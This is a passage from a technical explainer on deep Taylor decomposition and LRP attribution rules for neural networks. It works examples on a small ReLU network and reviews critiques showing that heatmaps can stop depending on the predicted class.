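where the sum in the denominator runs over all the neuron's inputs. The bias affects the position of the root, but it has dropped out of the fractions. These add up to 1, so the rule conserves the neuron's credit for every direction that leads to a root. The credits are also non-negative if vᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ, or is zero, for every input.

The direction v can be chosen freely, just as the root could for the whole network. For h₁ alone, the four roots in the second section's table divided the same value of 3 in four different ways. Montavon and colleagues narrow the choice by requiring the root to be an input that the neuron could actually receive. The possible inputs depend on the layer, which leads to three propagation rules. In the table of rules, wᵢ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and wᵢ⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero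 otherwise.

| Rule | Permitted inputs | Direction vᵢ | Input i's share, before dividing by the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | any real numbers | wᵢ | wᵢ² |
| z+ | zero or positive | xᵢ if wᵢ > 0, otherwise 0 | xᵢwᵢ⁺ |
| z-B | from lᵢ ≤ 0 to uᵢ ≥ 0 | xᵢ − lᵢ if wᵢ > 0, xᵢ − uᵢ if wᵢ < 0 | xᵢwᵢ − lᵢwᵢ⁺ − uᵢwᵢ⁻ |

The w² rule uses the root nearest to the input, which lies along the direction of the weights because they are perpendicular to the neuron's boundary. It divides credit in proportions that depend only on the weights, so an input can receive credit even when its value is zero. At (0, 2) in the running network, for example, only h₂ is active, with an output of 2, and the rule gives x₁ a credit of 0.4. The root is (−0.4, 1.2), which would be invalid if inputs could not be negative.

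The z+ rule is for neurons whose inputs come from other ReLUs. To find a root, it shrinks the inputs with positive weights towards zero and leaves the others unchanged. When those inputs reach zero, only negative terms and the bias remain, so if the bias is zero or negative, the neuron must have switched off along the way. No input becomes negative, so the root is always permitted.

The z-B rule is for pixels, whose values lie between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. It moves each input towards whichever limit lowers the sum. If every input reached its limit, no term would be positive, so again there is a root along the path if the bias isn't positive. This rule can credit a pixel for being dark. The unit max(0, x₂ − x₁) from the previous section detects a dark pixel next to a bright one. At (0, 1), with limits of 0 and 1, the z-B rule gives each pixel 0.5, whereas gradient × input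 gave all the credit to the bright one.

Requiring a permitted root can leave several options, since all four roots for h₁ in the second section are non-negative. The nearest non-negative root is a natural choice, but finding it generally means solving an optimisation problem for every neuron. Montavon and colleagues instead use a formula that gives a root further away.

The condition on the bias matters too. A neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 5) with non-negative inputs has no permitted root, because its output is at least 5. At (1, 1), where the output is 7, the z+ rule still gives 3.5 to each input, but those credits come from expanding at the root (−2.5, −2.5), which no ReLU layer could produce.

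### The rules on the running network

Both biases in the running network are zero or negative, so all three rules apply at (2, 1). The z-B rule needs limits on each input, here 0 and 3. The table gives each unit's root and the resulting credits.

| Rule | Root for h₁ | Credits from h₁ | Root for h₂ | Credits from h₂ | Total credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | (0.8, 1.6) | 2.4 and 0.6 | (1.6, 0.2) | 0.4 and 1.6 | 2.8 and 2.2 |
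| z+ | (0.5, 1) | 3 and 0 | (1, 0.5) | 1 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| z-B | (1, 2) | 2 and 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1 and 1 | 3 and 2 |

For h₁, the weights are 2 and −1, so the w² rule divides the credit of 3 in the ratio 4 to 1. The z+ rule uses only positive weights, so it gives all 3 to x₁. For the z-B rule, the direction is (2 − 0, 1 − 3) = (2, −2), so the products vᵢwᵢ are 4 and 2, and x₁ gets twice as much as x₂. For h₂, both weights are positive, so the z+ and z-B rules shrink both inputs towards zero. Each input's term is 2, so the credit of 2 splits evenly.

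All three divisions sum to 5 and contain no negative credit. Montavon and colleagues prove that the credits sum to the output and are never negative for every network with one hidden layer, biases of zero or less, and an output that is the plain sum of its hidden units. This guarantee does little to settle which division is right, since the credit for x₂ ranges from 1 to 2.2.

The kinks left the whole network with only one exact root in the input's linear region. The neuron-by-neuron method avoids this restriction by using a different root for each unit. None of the roots in the table is a root of the whole network. At (0.8, 1.6), for example, h₁ is zero but h₂ is 2. The total credits for (2, 1) are therefore not relative to any single reference input.

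### LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ

Layer-wise relevance propagation had its own rules before anyone connected them with Taylor expansions. The basic one, LRP-0, divides a neuron's credit in proportion to the terms in its sum:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ, with zₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ.

Because the denominator includes the bias, the bias receives a share of the credit as if it were another input. In the running network, h₁ passes 4 and −1 to the inputs. The input terms in h₂ are 2 and 2, and its bias is −2, so h₂ passes 2 to each input and −2 to its bias. The inputs receive totals of 6 and 1.

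LRP-ε adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zₖ, so that the denominator is never zero. The extra term absorbs some of the credit, most of all at neurons whose positive and negative terms nearly cancel. LRP-γ favours positive contributions by replacing each weight w with w + γw⁺, and treats the bias in the same way. As γ grows, LRP-γ approaches the z+ rule, a result that *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) lists as already known. The next table applies these rules to h₁ and h₂ at (2, 1), with ε large enough to make its effect visible.

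| Rule | Credit of x₁ | Credit of x₂ | Credit of the bias in h₂ | Absorbed by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 2 | 3.4 | 0.4 | −1 | 2.2 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.5 | 5.1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0 |
| LRP-γ, limit of very large γ | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Samek and colleagues interpret each of these rules as a Taylor expansion. For LRP-0, the reference point is the origin. For LRP-ε, it is δx, a shrunken copy of the input, with δ = ε/(zₖ + ε). For h₁ in the table, δ is 0.4 and the reference point is (0.8, 0.4). The sum inside h₁ at that point is 1.2, which is the part of h₁'s credit that ε absorbs. For LRP-γ, the reference point lies on a line along which all the inputs shrink, but those with positive weights shrink faster.

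A negative bias complicates this interpretation. The sum inside h₂ is −2 at the origin, so the origin is beyond the kink, and the credits the inputs receive from h₂ add up to 2 more than h₂'s own credit. The supplement to the 2015 preprint derives a version that stops at the kink. This z-rule uses the direction v = x and, like every rule derived from a root, leaves the bias out of the denominator. It gives the inputs 4 and −1 from h₁ and 1 and 1 from h₂, for totals of 5 and 0. Integrated gradients with an all-zero reference gave the same credits in the previous section. The two methods always agree for a sum of hidden units with biases of zero or less, because both divide each active unit's output in proportion to the terms xᵢwᵢ.

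The older αβ-rule of Bach and colleagues distributes α times the credit among the positive terms and −β times the credit among the negative ones, where α − β = 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, h₁ would give 6 to x₁ and −3 to x₂. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule when inputs are non-negative, and Samek and colleagues list this as the only version of the αβ-rule that corresponds to a Taylor expansion.

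### Why LRP-0 is gradient × input

The LRP-0 credits of 6 and 1 are the same as the gradient × input credits. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved that the two methods agree for any network with piecewise linear activations, as long as LRP-0's denominators include the biases.

The proof for ReLUs is short if we look at credit per unit of activation, cⱼ = Rⱼ/aⱼ. For an active neuron k, the denominator zₖ is equal to the activation aₖ. Dividing the LRP-0 formula by aⱼ therefore gives

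cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖcₖ,

where the sum runs over the active neurons that j feeds. This is the chain rule for the derivative of the output with respect to aⱼ. Both calculations start from 1 at the output neuron, whose credit is its own activation, so they agree all the way down and the credit of input i is xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Inactive neurons drop out of both, since they have no credit to pass on and a slope of zero. In the running network, c for x₁ is 2 + 1 = 3, which is the slope found in the first section.

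Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give a more general version in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They show that LRP-ε multiplies each input by a modified gradient, which replaces the slope of each neuron's activation function with the ratio of the neuron's output to its pre-activation. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is not.

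The proof also shows that small denominators are not a real problem in a ReLU network, because a neuron's credit shrinks along with its activation and the ratio Rₖ/zₖ stays equal to the slope. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends computing LRP-0 as gradient × input, which avoids having to stabilise a fraction with an arbitrary ε. A larger ε does change the result. For a network modelling a simple chaotic system, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* used ε = 0.1 and obtained scores that resembled gradient × input but were smoother.

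Passing credit back layer by layer therefore does not by itself improve on the gradient. With LRP-0, the many small expansions give the same credits as one evaluation of the gradient, and these credits still fail to sum to the output when there are biases. Any improvement has to come from the other rules.

Credits from gradient × input can jump where those from the z+ rule change continuously. As the input crosses the boundary of h₂ at (1, 0.5), the output stays at 1.5, but gradient × input jumps from 2 and −0.5 to 3 and 0.5. The z+ rule gives 1.5 and 0 on both sides, because h₂ has almost no credit to distribute just after it switches on. The 2017 tutorial shows the same difference with a ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂). Close to (2, 2), gradient × input gives nearly all the credit to whichever input is slightly larger, while the z+ rule gives about 1 to each.

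On VGG-16, Gibaru and Nyiri found that adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 changed the LRP-0 heatmap by 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.06 to 0.11 per cent for the other rules they tried. They also derive LRP-0, the z+ rule and the αβ-rule without a Taylor expansion, by treating each rule as the conserving flow of credit whose proportions match a chosen reference flow, such as the positive contributions in the forward pass. The analyst still has some freedom, because they must choose a reference flow instead of a root for each neuron.

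### Deeper networks and the relevance model

The derivations so far relied on a hidden unit's credit being equal to its activation, which is no longer true with more layers. The credit of a neuron in the middle of a network depends on the activations below it through the neuron itself, every later layer, and the backward pass that returned the credit. Expanding the credit exactly as a function of those activations would be as hard as expanding the whole network.

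Montavon and colleagues approximate a neuron's credit with a relevance model, a simpler function that is easy to expand. In the usual model, the credit is the neuron's activation times a factor, Rₖ = aₖcₖ, where cₖ is treated as a positive constant. The credit then behaves like the output of the same ReLU neuron with its weights and bias multiplied by cₖ. This scaling doesn't change the neuron's roots, so the rules apply unchanged.

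Montavon and colleagues use induction to extend this to all layers. At the output, the factor is exactly 1. If the product form holds in one layer, the z+ rule gives the layer below the credits Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ, with

cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ⁺ · Rₖ / (Σⱼ′ aⱼ′wⱼ′ₖ⁺).

This is a product again, and the factor cⱼ is never negative. But cⱼ varies with the activations, which appear in both Rₖ and the denominator, so treating it as constant is an approximation. The argument for this approximation is that changing one activation has little effect on cⱼ, because the sums also contain many other neurons.

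We can measure the error in the running network if we treat x₁ and x₂ as outputs of an earlier ReLU layer. Under the z+ rule, x₁ has a credit of 4 at (2, 1), so its factor is 2. Raising x₁ by 10 per cent, to 2.2, raises the factor to about 2.07. A constant factor would predict a credit of 4.4, but the actual credit is 4.55. There is little dilution with only two neurons in a layer, and the approximation could be more accurate in a wide layer. The next section considers whether it is in practice. With LRP-0, the factor is the gradient, which is constant within a linear region.

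Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, extend the same technique beyond neural networks to support vector machines, which classify an input by its similarity to stored examples. They rewrite these machines as three-layer networks with the same decision boundary. The first layer has one linear unit for each pair of examples from opposite classes. Each unit's credit is a product of terms that depend on the input in complicated ways, so the researchers expand only the linear term and hold the others constant. They state when this is most accurate, for instance when a single pair dominates the decision. They also let the user place each reference point anywhere between the origin and the midpoint of the pair, and found that intermediate positions gave the most accurate explanations.

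### Trained and training-free versions

The 2015 preprint offers two relevance models. The min-max model is a small additional network that learns to predict a neuron's credit. For a neuron k with inputs xᵢ from the layer below, it computes

yⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢmᵢⱼ + qⱼ), and estimates Rₖ as Σⱼ yⱼ.

The term qⱼ acts as a bias, but it depends on the credits Rₗ of the layer above: qⱼ = min(0, Σₗ Rₗmₗⱼ + dⱼ). The weights m and constants d are trained to minimise the mean squared difference between the estimated and actual credit. Since qⱼ cannot be positive, it can only reduce a unit's activation, and it keeps yⱼ at zero when the features the unit detects have no support from the layers above. The model has the same form as a network with one hidden layer, so the earlier rules apply, with mᵢⱼ in place of the original weights.

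This version conserves the output only approximately, because the estimated credit matches the actual one only up to a fitting error. The expansion also approximates qⱼ as constant, although the credits above it depend on the input. Another drawback is that the proportions come from the weights of the additional network rather than those of the network being explained.

The training-free version avoids this, and it is the one that scales to large networks. It assumes that each neuron k pools the activations xⱼ of a group of ReLU units, for example by adding them or taking the largest. If the layer above used the z+ rule, the neuron's credit is exactly

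Rₖ = (Σⱼ xⱼ) · cₖ · dₖ,

where cₖ is the pooled value divided by the plain sum of the group, and dₖ collects the influence of the higher layers. Holding cₖ and dₖ constant leaves a plain sum of ReLUs, which has the form of the running network.

These approximations differ in quality. With sum-pooling, cₖ is always 1, so holding it constant introduces no error. With max-pooling, activations of 3 and 1 give cₖ = 3/4, but if the smaller one rises to 3, cₖ falls to 1/2. The term dₖ is the same kind of factor as before, and dilution is again the argument for holding it constant. The derivation also requires the z+ rule in every layer except the first, which can use the z-B or w² rule instead.

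Within each group, the credit then splits in proportion to the activations. For activations of 3 and 1, the shares are 3/4 and 1/4, even if the network used only the maximum. Bach and colleagues had given all the credit to the largest activation, as the gradient does. Montavon and colleagues prefer the proportional split because the credits don't jump when a different unit becomes the largest.

### Pairs of handwritten digits

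The first experiments used images of 28 × 56 pixels, each showing two handwritten digits from MNIST side by side. The network had to detect whether one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3. The other digit was a distractor between 4 and 9. The target output was 100 if such a digit was present and 0 otherwise, so that every positive example had about the same amount of credit to distribute.

The smaller network added up the outputs of 400 hidden ReLU units. Its biases started at zero and could only become negative. Montavon and colleagues trained it for 300,000 steps, with pixel values from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white. They used these two values as the limits in the z-B rule. The larger network had two such layers. It added the outputs of its first 400 units in groups of four, fed the 100 sums to another 400 units, and added up the outputs of those units to give the final output.

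For comparison, they also computed sensitivity scores and a Taylor expansion of the whole network around the nearest point where the output fell below a tenth of its original value. This expansion could leave up to a tenth of the output unassigned even if the remainder was zero. They plotted the sum of each heatmap's credits against the network's output, with one point per image, so a conservative method puts every point on the diagonal.

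| Method | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | not conservative; uneven, with high scores at the empty border | not conservative; noisy and incomplete |
| Whole-network expansion | mostly positive, but loses much of the output | positive, but loses much of the output; noisy and incomplete |
| Deep Taylor, w² rule | conservative and positive; blurred and slightly misaligned | – |
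| Deep Taylor, z-B rule for pixels | conservative and positive; blurred, but complete and well aligned | min-max: nearly conservative; training-free: exactly conservative; both positive and complete |

The plots are good evidence against the whole-network expansion, whose remainder was large in practice, but weaker evidence for deep Taylor decomposition. With one hidden layer, conservation is a theorem, so the plots mainly confirm that the code was correct. With two, the training-free version is conservative because the shares at each neuron sum to 1 by construction, however poorly the factors are approximated. Its points would therefore fall on the diagonal even if the relevance model were wrong.

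The location of the credit is a more informative test, but Montavon and colleagues judged it by eye. In the smaller network, every method, including sensitivity analysis, put most of its credit on the digit to detect. The methods differed in how completely their heatmaps covered that digit. In the larger network, the two relevance models produced heatmaps of similar quality, which is a reason to prefer the one that needed no training.

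### CaffeNet and GoogLeNet

Montavon and colleagues then applied the training-free version to CaffeNet and the deeper, more accurate GoogLeNet, two image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Searching for a root of the whole network would have taken too much computation, so they compared the method only with sensitivity analysis in the main experiment. They used the z-B rule in the first layer and the z+ rule everywhere else, and added up the credits of each pixel's three colour values.

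Neither network met the method's assumptions. Both had positive biases, which can leave a neuron without a permitted root. Montavon and colleagues treated each positive bias as an extra neuron by adding max(0, b) to the denominator. For the neuron max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 5) at (1, 1), this gives 1 to each input and 5 to the bias, instead of 3.5 to each input. The inputs' credits look more reasonable, but they no longer sum to the neuron's output, so the heatmap can add up to only part of the class score. The networks also contained normalisation layers, which rescale activations, and the backward pass skipped them.

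On test pictures from two free image collections, the heatmaps covered whole objects, while sensitivity analysis concentrated on a few pixels. The heatmaps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head, the flame above some matches, the wheels of a motorcycle and both frogs in a picture of two. They gave little credit to distracting patterns such as the horizontal lines above the cat. The method did worse on overlapping sheep against a background of the same colour and on a scooter in a busy street, where much of the credit went to the background. Montavon and colleagues attribute this to the network as well as the method.

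On a picture of a volcano, the credit lay along both sides of the outline, which makes sense because an edge detector needs both. Enlarging the heatmap revealed a grid that came from the network's design. Its spacing varied with the size of the steps in which the first layer moves across the image, which is four pixels in CaffeNet and two in GoogLeNet.

The two networks' heatmaps were very similar, though GoogLeNet's were more concentrated on the relevant objects. Montavon and colleagues took the similarity as a sign that the method works well with different architectures. It could also mean that the heatmaps depend only weakly on what distinguishes the networks, and a small set of pictures without numerical scores is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

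A supplement to the preprint compares these heatmaps with those of the older LRP rules. The best settings for LRP varied from case to case. The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, but it made GoogLeNet's heatmaps too sparse and produced a lot of negative credit on the digits. Deep Taylor decomposition gave consistent results without adjustment, but the LRP heatmaps were sharper, showed less of the grid pattern and put very little credit on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues acknowledged this advantage and left explaining it to future work.

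Their 2017 tutorial instead advises readers to adapt the network to the method by constraining biases to be zero or negative during training, using sum-pooling rather than max-pooling, and using few fully connected layers. It still recommends α = 2 and β = 1 in the hidden layers when a heatmap is too diffuse or should include negative credits, even though no root point justifies that rule.

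## Do the neuron-by-neuron expansions meet their own conditions?

In a network with one hidden layer and biases of zero or less, deep Taylor decomposition leaves no remainder, because each hidden unit's credit equals its activation and the unit's only kink is at the root. Deeper networks lack this guarantee because the function being expanded, a neuron's credit, also depends on the layers above, which have kinks of their own. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Leon Sixt and Tim Landgraf asked whether the method's roots are valid for this more complicated function, and to what extent the theory determines the credits.

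### Kinks in the layers above

Their first proposition is that expanding layer by layer cannot enlarge the region in which a root is valid. This follows from conservation, which requires the credits in a layer to sum to the output. Wherever all the credits are linear functions of the activations below, the output is too, so the region where every credit is linear must fit inside a linear region of the network. Layer-by-layer expansion is therefore still confined to the tiny regions that made a single large expansion unreliable.

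The proposition concerns all the credits of a layer together, but a root can be valid for a single neuron even if it lies outside the network's region. In the running network, the origin is a valid root for h₁, whose credits of 4 and −1 sum exactly to its activation of 3. The origin is outside the network's region because h₂ is inactive near it, which makes the gradient of the whole network there (2, −1) instead of (3, 1). This doesn't affect h₁, whose credit doesn't depend on h₂.

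With more layers, a neuron's credit depends on the rest of the network. Montavon and colleagues' relevance model treats this dependence as a constant factor. Sixt and Landgraf object that the factor can't be constant everywhere, because a different input can change the output completely. They accept that it could be nearly constant if the root is in the same linear region as the input.

The previous section measured the error for a 10 per cent change in x₁, which was small. But a root is a long way off, at the point where the neuron switches off. Suppose that x₁ is the output of an earlier neuron, which can switch off while x₂ stays at 1. Under the z+ rule, x₁ then has the credit

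R₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − 1) + x₁² / (x₁ + 2).

| x₁ | Credit R₁ | Factor R₁/x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| close to 0 | close to 0 | close to 0 |

The relevance model holds the factor at 2 all the way to the root, where the factor is actually zero. The slope of R₁ at x₁ = 0 is also zero, so a first-order expansion of the actual R₁ from that root would assign no credit and leave all 4 in the remainder. The propagation rule still conserves the 4 because its shares are defined to add up to 1.

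A wider layer would make the factor less sensitive to any single activation, which was the original argument for holding it constant. But moving to the root switches off one neuron by changing activations in the layer below, and those activations also feed the other neurons, so many of the factor's terms can change at once.

### A test on a random network

Sixt and Landgraf checked the roots numerically. Their network had three ReLU layers, with ten inputs, ten units per layer, random weights and, as Montavon and colleagues had recommended, biases of zero or less. They calculated the roots explicitly, which the propagation rules normally make unnecessary, for 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1. They then compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input, because the two must be equal if both points are in the same linear region.

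With LRP-γ and γ = 1, the gradients were equal for only 38.70 per cent of the roots. The other rules tested, LRP-0, w² and z+, also fell short of 100 per cent. In 13.85 per cent of cases under LRP-γ, the network's output was exactly the same at the root as at the input, so comparing the two points cannot explain the output.

Points in the same region have equal gradients, but points in different regions can too, so some of the roots that passed the check may also have been invalid. The check is too strict in another way, because a root can be valid for one neuron but fail for the whole network, as the origin does for h₁. The published pseudocode also departs from the theory's relevance model by calculating the distance to the root from a neuron's credit instead of its activation. The two are equal only where the factor relating them is 1, so some of the points tested in the lower layers are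 not where the neuron switches off.

The network was also small and untrained. Sixt and Landgraf argue that this is acceptable because one counterexample disproves a general claim, and they expect worse results in deeper networks because these can have more regions. The test shows that nothing in the method keeps roots inside the valid region, but the 38.70 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often roots leave it in a trained image classifier.

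### Fixed roots and moving roots

Suppose that every root did satisfy the condition. The credits would then depend on whether the roots move when the input changes slightly.

A neuron's credit contains the term (aⱼ − ãⱼ), its activation minus the activation at the root. The next expansion down differentiates this credit. If the root stays fixed, its derivative is zero, and what remains is the ordinary slope. The same happens in every layer, so the slopes multiply as in the chain rule and the roots chosen in the upper layers drop out. When the neurons share one root x̃ in the input layer, the result is

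Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ).

By this second proposition, the whole recursive procedure gives the same credits as one gradient evaluation and one root. With an all-zero root, the procedure becomes gradient × input, so the proposition generalises the known result for LRP-0. Sixt and Landgraf point out that a fixed root is also a reasonable choice, because an analyst could search for it once per linear region and reuse it. But the credits would jump at the edges of regions just as the gradient does, and deep Taylor decomposition was meant to be more stable than the gradient.

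The z+ rule avoids this because its roots move. For h₁, it lowers x₁ until the unit switches off, which puts the root at (x₂/2, x₂). At (2, 1), the root is (0.5, 1), and the credits of x₁ and x₂ are 3 and 0. Fixing the root at (0.5, 1) would give the same credits at this input. If x₂ then rises by 0.1, the moving root gives credits of 2.9 and 0, while the fixed root gives 3 and −0.1. An earlier layer would divide the credit of x₁ according to how that credit responds to such changes, so the two choices can lead to different heatmaps even though they give the same root, credits and total for this layer at (2, 1).

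The third proposition expresses this in a formula. Each step back through the network multiplies the slopes by a term containing the derivative of the root, and the theory does not restrict that derivative. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the method can justify any explanation, but the proposition shows only that one term is free. It does not construct a root for every possible heatmap, and conservation and the permitted range of inputs still rule out some heatmaps. Sixt's doctoral thesis (2024) restates the overall result that the method is either under-constrained or reduces to gradient × input.

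### Giving all the credit to x₂

Even without any derivatives of roots, the choice of roots leaves a lot of freedom in the running network. At the input (2, 1), we can choose the root (2, 4) for h₁ and (2, 0) for h₂, since each sets the sum inside its unit to zero. Both roots have the same x₁ as the input, so x₁ gets no credit. x₂ gets −1 · (1 − 4) = 3 from h₁ and 2 · (1 − 0) = 2 from h₂, which adds up to the whole output of 5.

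These roots break none of the rules, since their coordinates are non-negative, the expansions leave no remainder, and the heatmap is positive and conservative. Both roots also lie on the edge of the region where both units are active, so they satisfy the condition that the random network's roots failed. The roots (0.5, 1) for h₁ and (0, 1) for h₂ are also non-negative and leave no remainder, but they assign the full credit of 5 to x₁. The root (0, 1) is outside that region because h₁ is inactive there, but it is still valid for h₂, whose credit doesn't depend on h₁.

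Conservation fixes the sum of the credits but not how it is divided between the inputs. With non-negative roots, x₁ can receive any total up to 6, and x₂ receives whatever brings the sum to 5. Limiting the inputs to between 0 and 3, as in the previous section's z-B example, excludes the root (2, 4) and narrows the range for x₁ to between 1 and 6.

As with the previous section's rules, no single reference input accounts for these credits. To give credits of 0 and 5 with the gradient (3, 1), the reference input would have to be (2, −4), but the network's output there is 8.

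In practice, Montavon and colleagues leave the user much less freedom than this. Each of their rules picks one root, so anyone who applies the z+ rule to the same network gets the same heatmap. But the rule is hard to justify. Sixt and Landgraf note that no result singles out the roots of deep Taylor decomposition in the way that four axioms uniquely determine Shapley values.

### Products of positive shares

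The theory permits many rules, including the z+ rule, but the z+ rule has a separate problem that grows with depth. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) traced this problem to the arithmetic of the backward pass.

Under the z+ rule, each neuron passes fixed non-negative shares of its credit to the neurons below. In the running network at (2, 1), h₁ passes all its credit to x₁, while h₂ passes half. If a layer above had two neurons, the first passing three quarters of its credit to h₁ and one quarter to h₂, and the second doing the reverse, x₁ would receive 87.5 per cent of the first neuron's credit and 62.5 per cent of the second's. The difference in x₁'s share is 25 percentage points between these two neurons, compared with 50 between h₁ and h₂.

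Another layer with the same mixture would halve the gap again. After ten such layers the gap would be about 0.05 points, and x₁ would receive close to 75 per cent of the credit whichever neuron the backward pass started from. The heatmap would then have the same pattern for every class, and only its total would depend on the class score.

Each layer's shares form a matrix, and the heatmap is the product of these matrices applied to the output's credit. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of the same column. The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces them with non-negative mixtures of themselves, which stay inside the cone, and with repeated multiplication the cone shrinks towards a single direction. The theorem requires the sequence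 of matrices to converge to a limit with no zero column and no two columns at right angles. In simulations, the product approached rank one exponentially fast.

Signed shares can prevent the collapse. If the first neuron's shares were 2 for h₁ and −1 for h₂, and the second neuron's were the reverse, the gap in x₁'s share would grow from 50 points to 150. This is why gradient × input, and therefore LRP-0, still depends on the later layers. The positivity Montavon and colleagues wanted in a heatmap therefore contributes to the failure. The w² and z-B rules also have non-negative shares, so the theorem covers all three deep Taylor rules.

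Conservation gives no warning of the problem, since the shares still add up to 1 in every layer.

Convolutional layers converge more slowly because each neuron receives input from only a small patch. If each patch is a single position, credit does not spread between positions, so the collapse happens separately at each one. Overlapping 3 × 3 patches let credit spread. Sixt and colleagues still found considerable convergence across the whole image in ResNet-50, whose last convolutional layers have a grid of only 7 × 7 positions.

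### Randomising the parameters

The theorem's prediction is easy to test. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues had proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the last layer, and checking whether the heatmaps changed. Randomising the last layer destroys the network's ability to classify, so an explanation of its decision should also change. The heatmaps of one popular method, guided backpropagation, stayed the same.

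Sixt and colleagues extended the test to several other methods, using 200 images for each of three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They also compared the heatmap for the correct class with one for a random class. In a third test, they inserted random credits at a chosen layer, passed them back and measured how closely the results pointed in the same direction. This showed at which layers the information disappeared.

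All but one of the methods that modify the backward pass converged. The αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 converged despite its negative shares. At the higher settings where it did not converge, its heatmaps were noisy. PatternAttribution, which had passed every test of shifted inputs, also converged, although the evidence for this is mostly empirical. Randomising the last layer could do little more than reverse the sign of its heatmap.

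The exception was DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. With this interaction removed, DeepLIFT also converged, as the theorem predicts.

Sixt and colleagues gave VGG-16 one image and computed a z+ heatmap for "Persian cat" and another for "King Charles spaniel". After both were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they were practically identical, differing by 0.000371 on a measure based on absolute differences. The heatmaps showed where the network had detected visible structure, but not which structure counted towards the cat.

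A 2017 tutorial by the method's originators describes a milder form of this problem. It recommends using few fully connected layers, even though the theorem's conditions hold best in them, because credit can otherwise lose its connection to the concept the network predicts.

### The CLEVR-XAI dispute

Arras, Osman and Samek challenged the practical importance of this result in 2022. Samek had helped develop deep Taylor decomposition. Their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, pairs computer-generated scenes of simple objects with questions, such as what shape a certain object has. Because a program draws the scenes, the exact pixels of the object each question is about are known. According to Sixt and Landgraf, the z+ heatmaps matched these target objects particularly well. Arras and colleagues suggested that the collapse might matter mainly in very deep networks.

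Sixt and Landgraf repeated the setup. Their relation network, which compares pairs of locations in the image, reached 93.47 per cent accuracy, against 93.3 per cent in the original study. For 1,000 cases, they compared the heatmap for the correct answer with one for a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "cube" in place of "sphere", and one for the correct answer to a different question about the same scene.

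The highlighted area moved when the question changed but looked the same when the answer changed. Pixels went from one end of the scale to the other about ten times as often when the question changed as when the answer did.

The network's design explains both results. Its convolutional layers produce an 8 × 8 grid, and the network forms all 64 × 64 pairs of positions. It attaches an encoding of the question to every pair before passing the pairs to later layers. The question therefore affects which neurons become active, and the z+ rule depends on the activations. The choice of answer enters only at the last layer, where the rule is insensitive to it.

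So both sides' findings can be correct. A heatmap that depends on the question but not the answer will still highlight the right object, which is all the benchmark scored. It is reasonable for the heatmaps for "cube" and "sphere" to highlight the same place, since the evidence for both answers comes from the same object. But without negative credits, they cannot show that the object's edges support one answer and oppose the other. Sixt and Landgraf point out that if someone altered the final layers so that the network called spheres cubes, the explanation would stay the same.

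### Mixing the rules

Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) had already proposed a composite remedy that applies LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the z+ rule in the convolutional layers. LRP-0's signed shares preserve the difference between classes where it would otherwise disappear fastest, and the z+ rule avoids the gradient's noise in the layers below. They found that the heatmaps changed with the class.

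Sixt and Landgraf consider this a limited improvement. If the last convolutional layer has an 8 × 8 grid, the z+ rule in effect gives each of the 64 positions a fixed pattern of pixels, which the upper layers can only strengthen, weaken or reverse. A composite heatmap can therefore show that the left half of the picture supports "cat" and the right half opposes it, but the detail within each area does not depend on the later convolutional layers. The remedy also relies on convolutional layers moving little credit between distant positions, so it would not work in a network that mixes positions early.

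A 2019 overview by Montavon and colleagues recommends a similar mixture of LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ. It advises users to study the properties of their network's layers and to ask people which kind of explanation they understand best. This is sensible in practice, but it moves the choice of rule even further from a Taylor expansion. Nothing about a root point justifies switching rules halfway through a network, and an explanation can be easy to understand without matching what the network computed.

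### What randomisation leaves unchanged

Alexander Binder, another author of the original method, and colleagues questioned the randomisation tests themselves in 2023. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) summarise their case in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. Methods that rank badly on randomisation tests can rank well on tests that remove the highest-credit pixels and watch the prediction change, so the two kinds of test cannot both measure faithfulness in the same sense. Binder and colleagues also argued that randomising from the top down tends to preserve the scale of the activations, so neurons with large activations still contribute strongly and a heatmap that follows them will look much the same.

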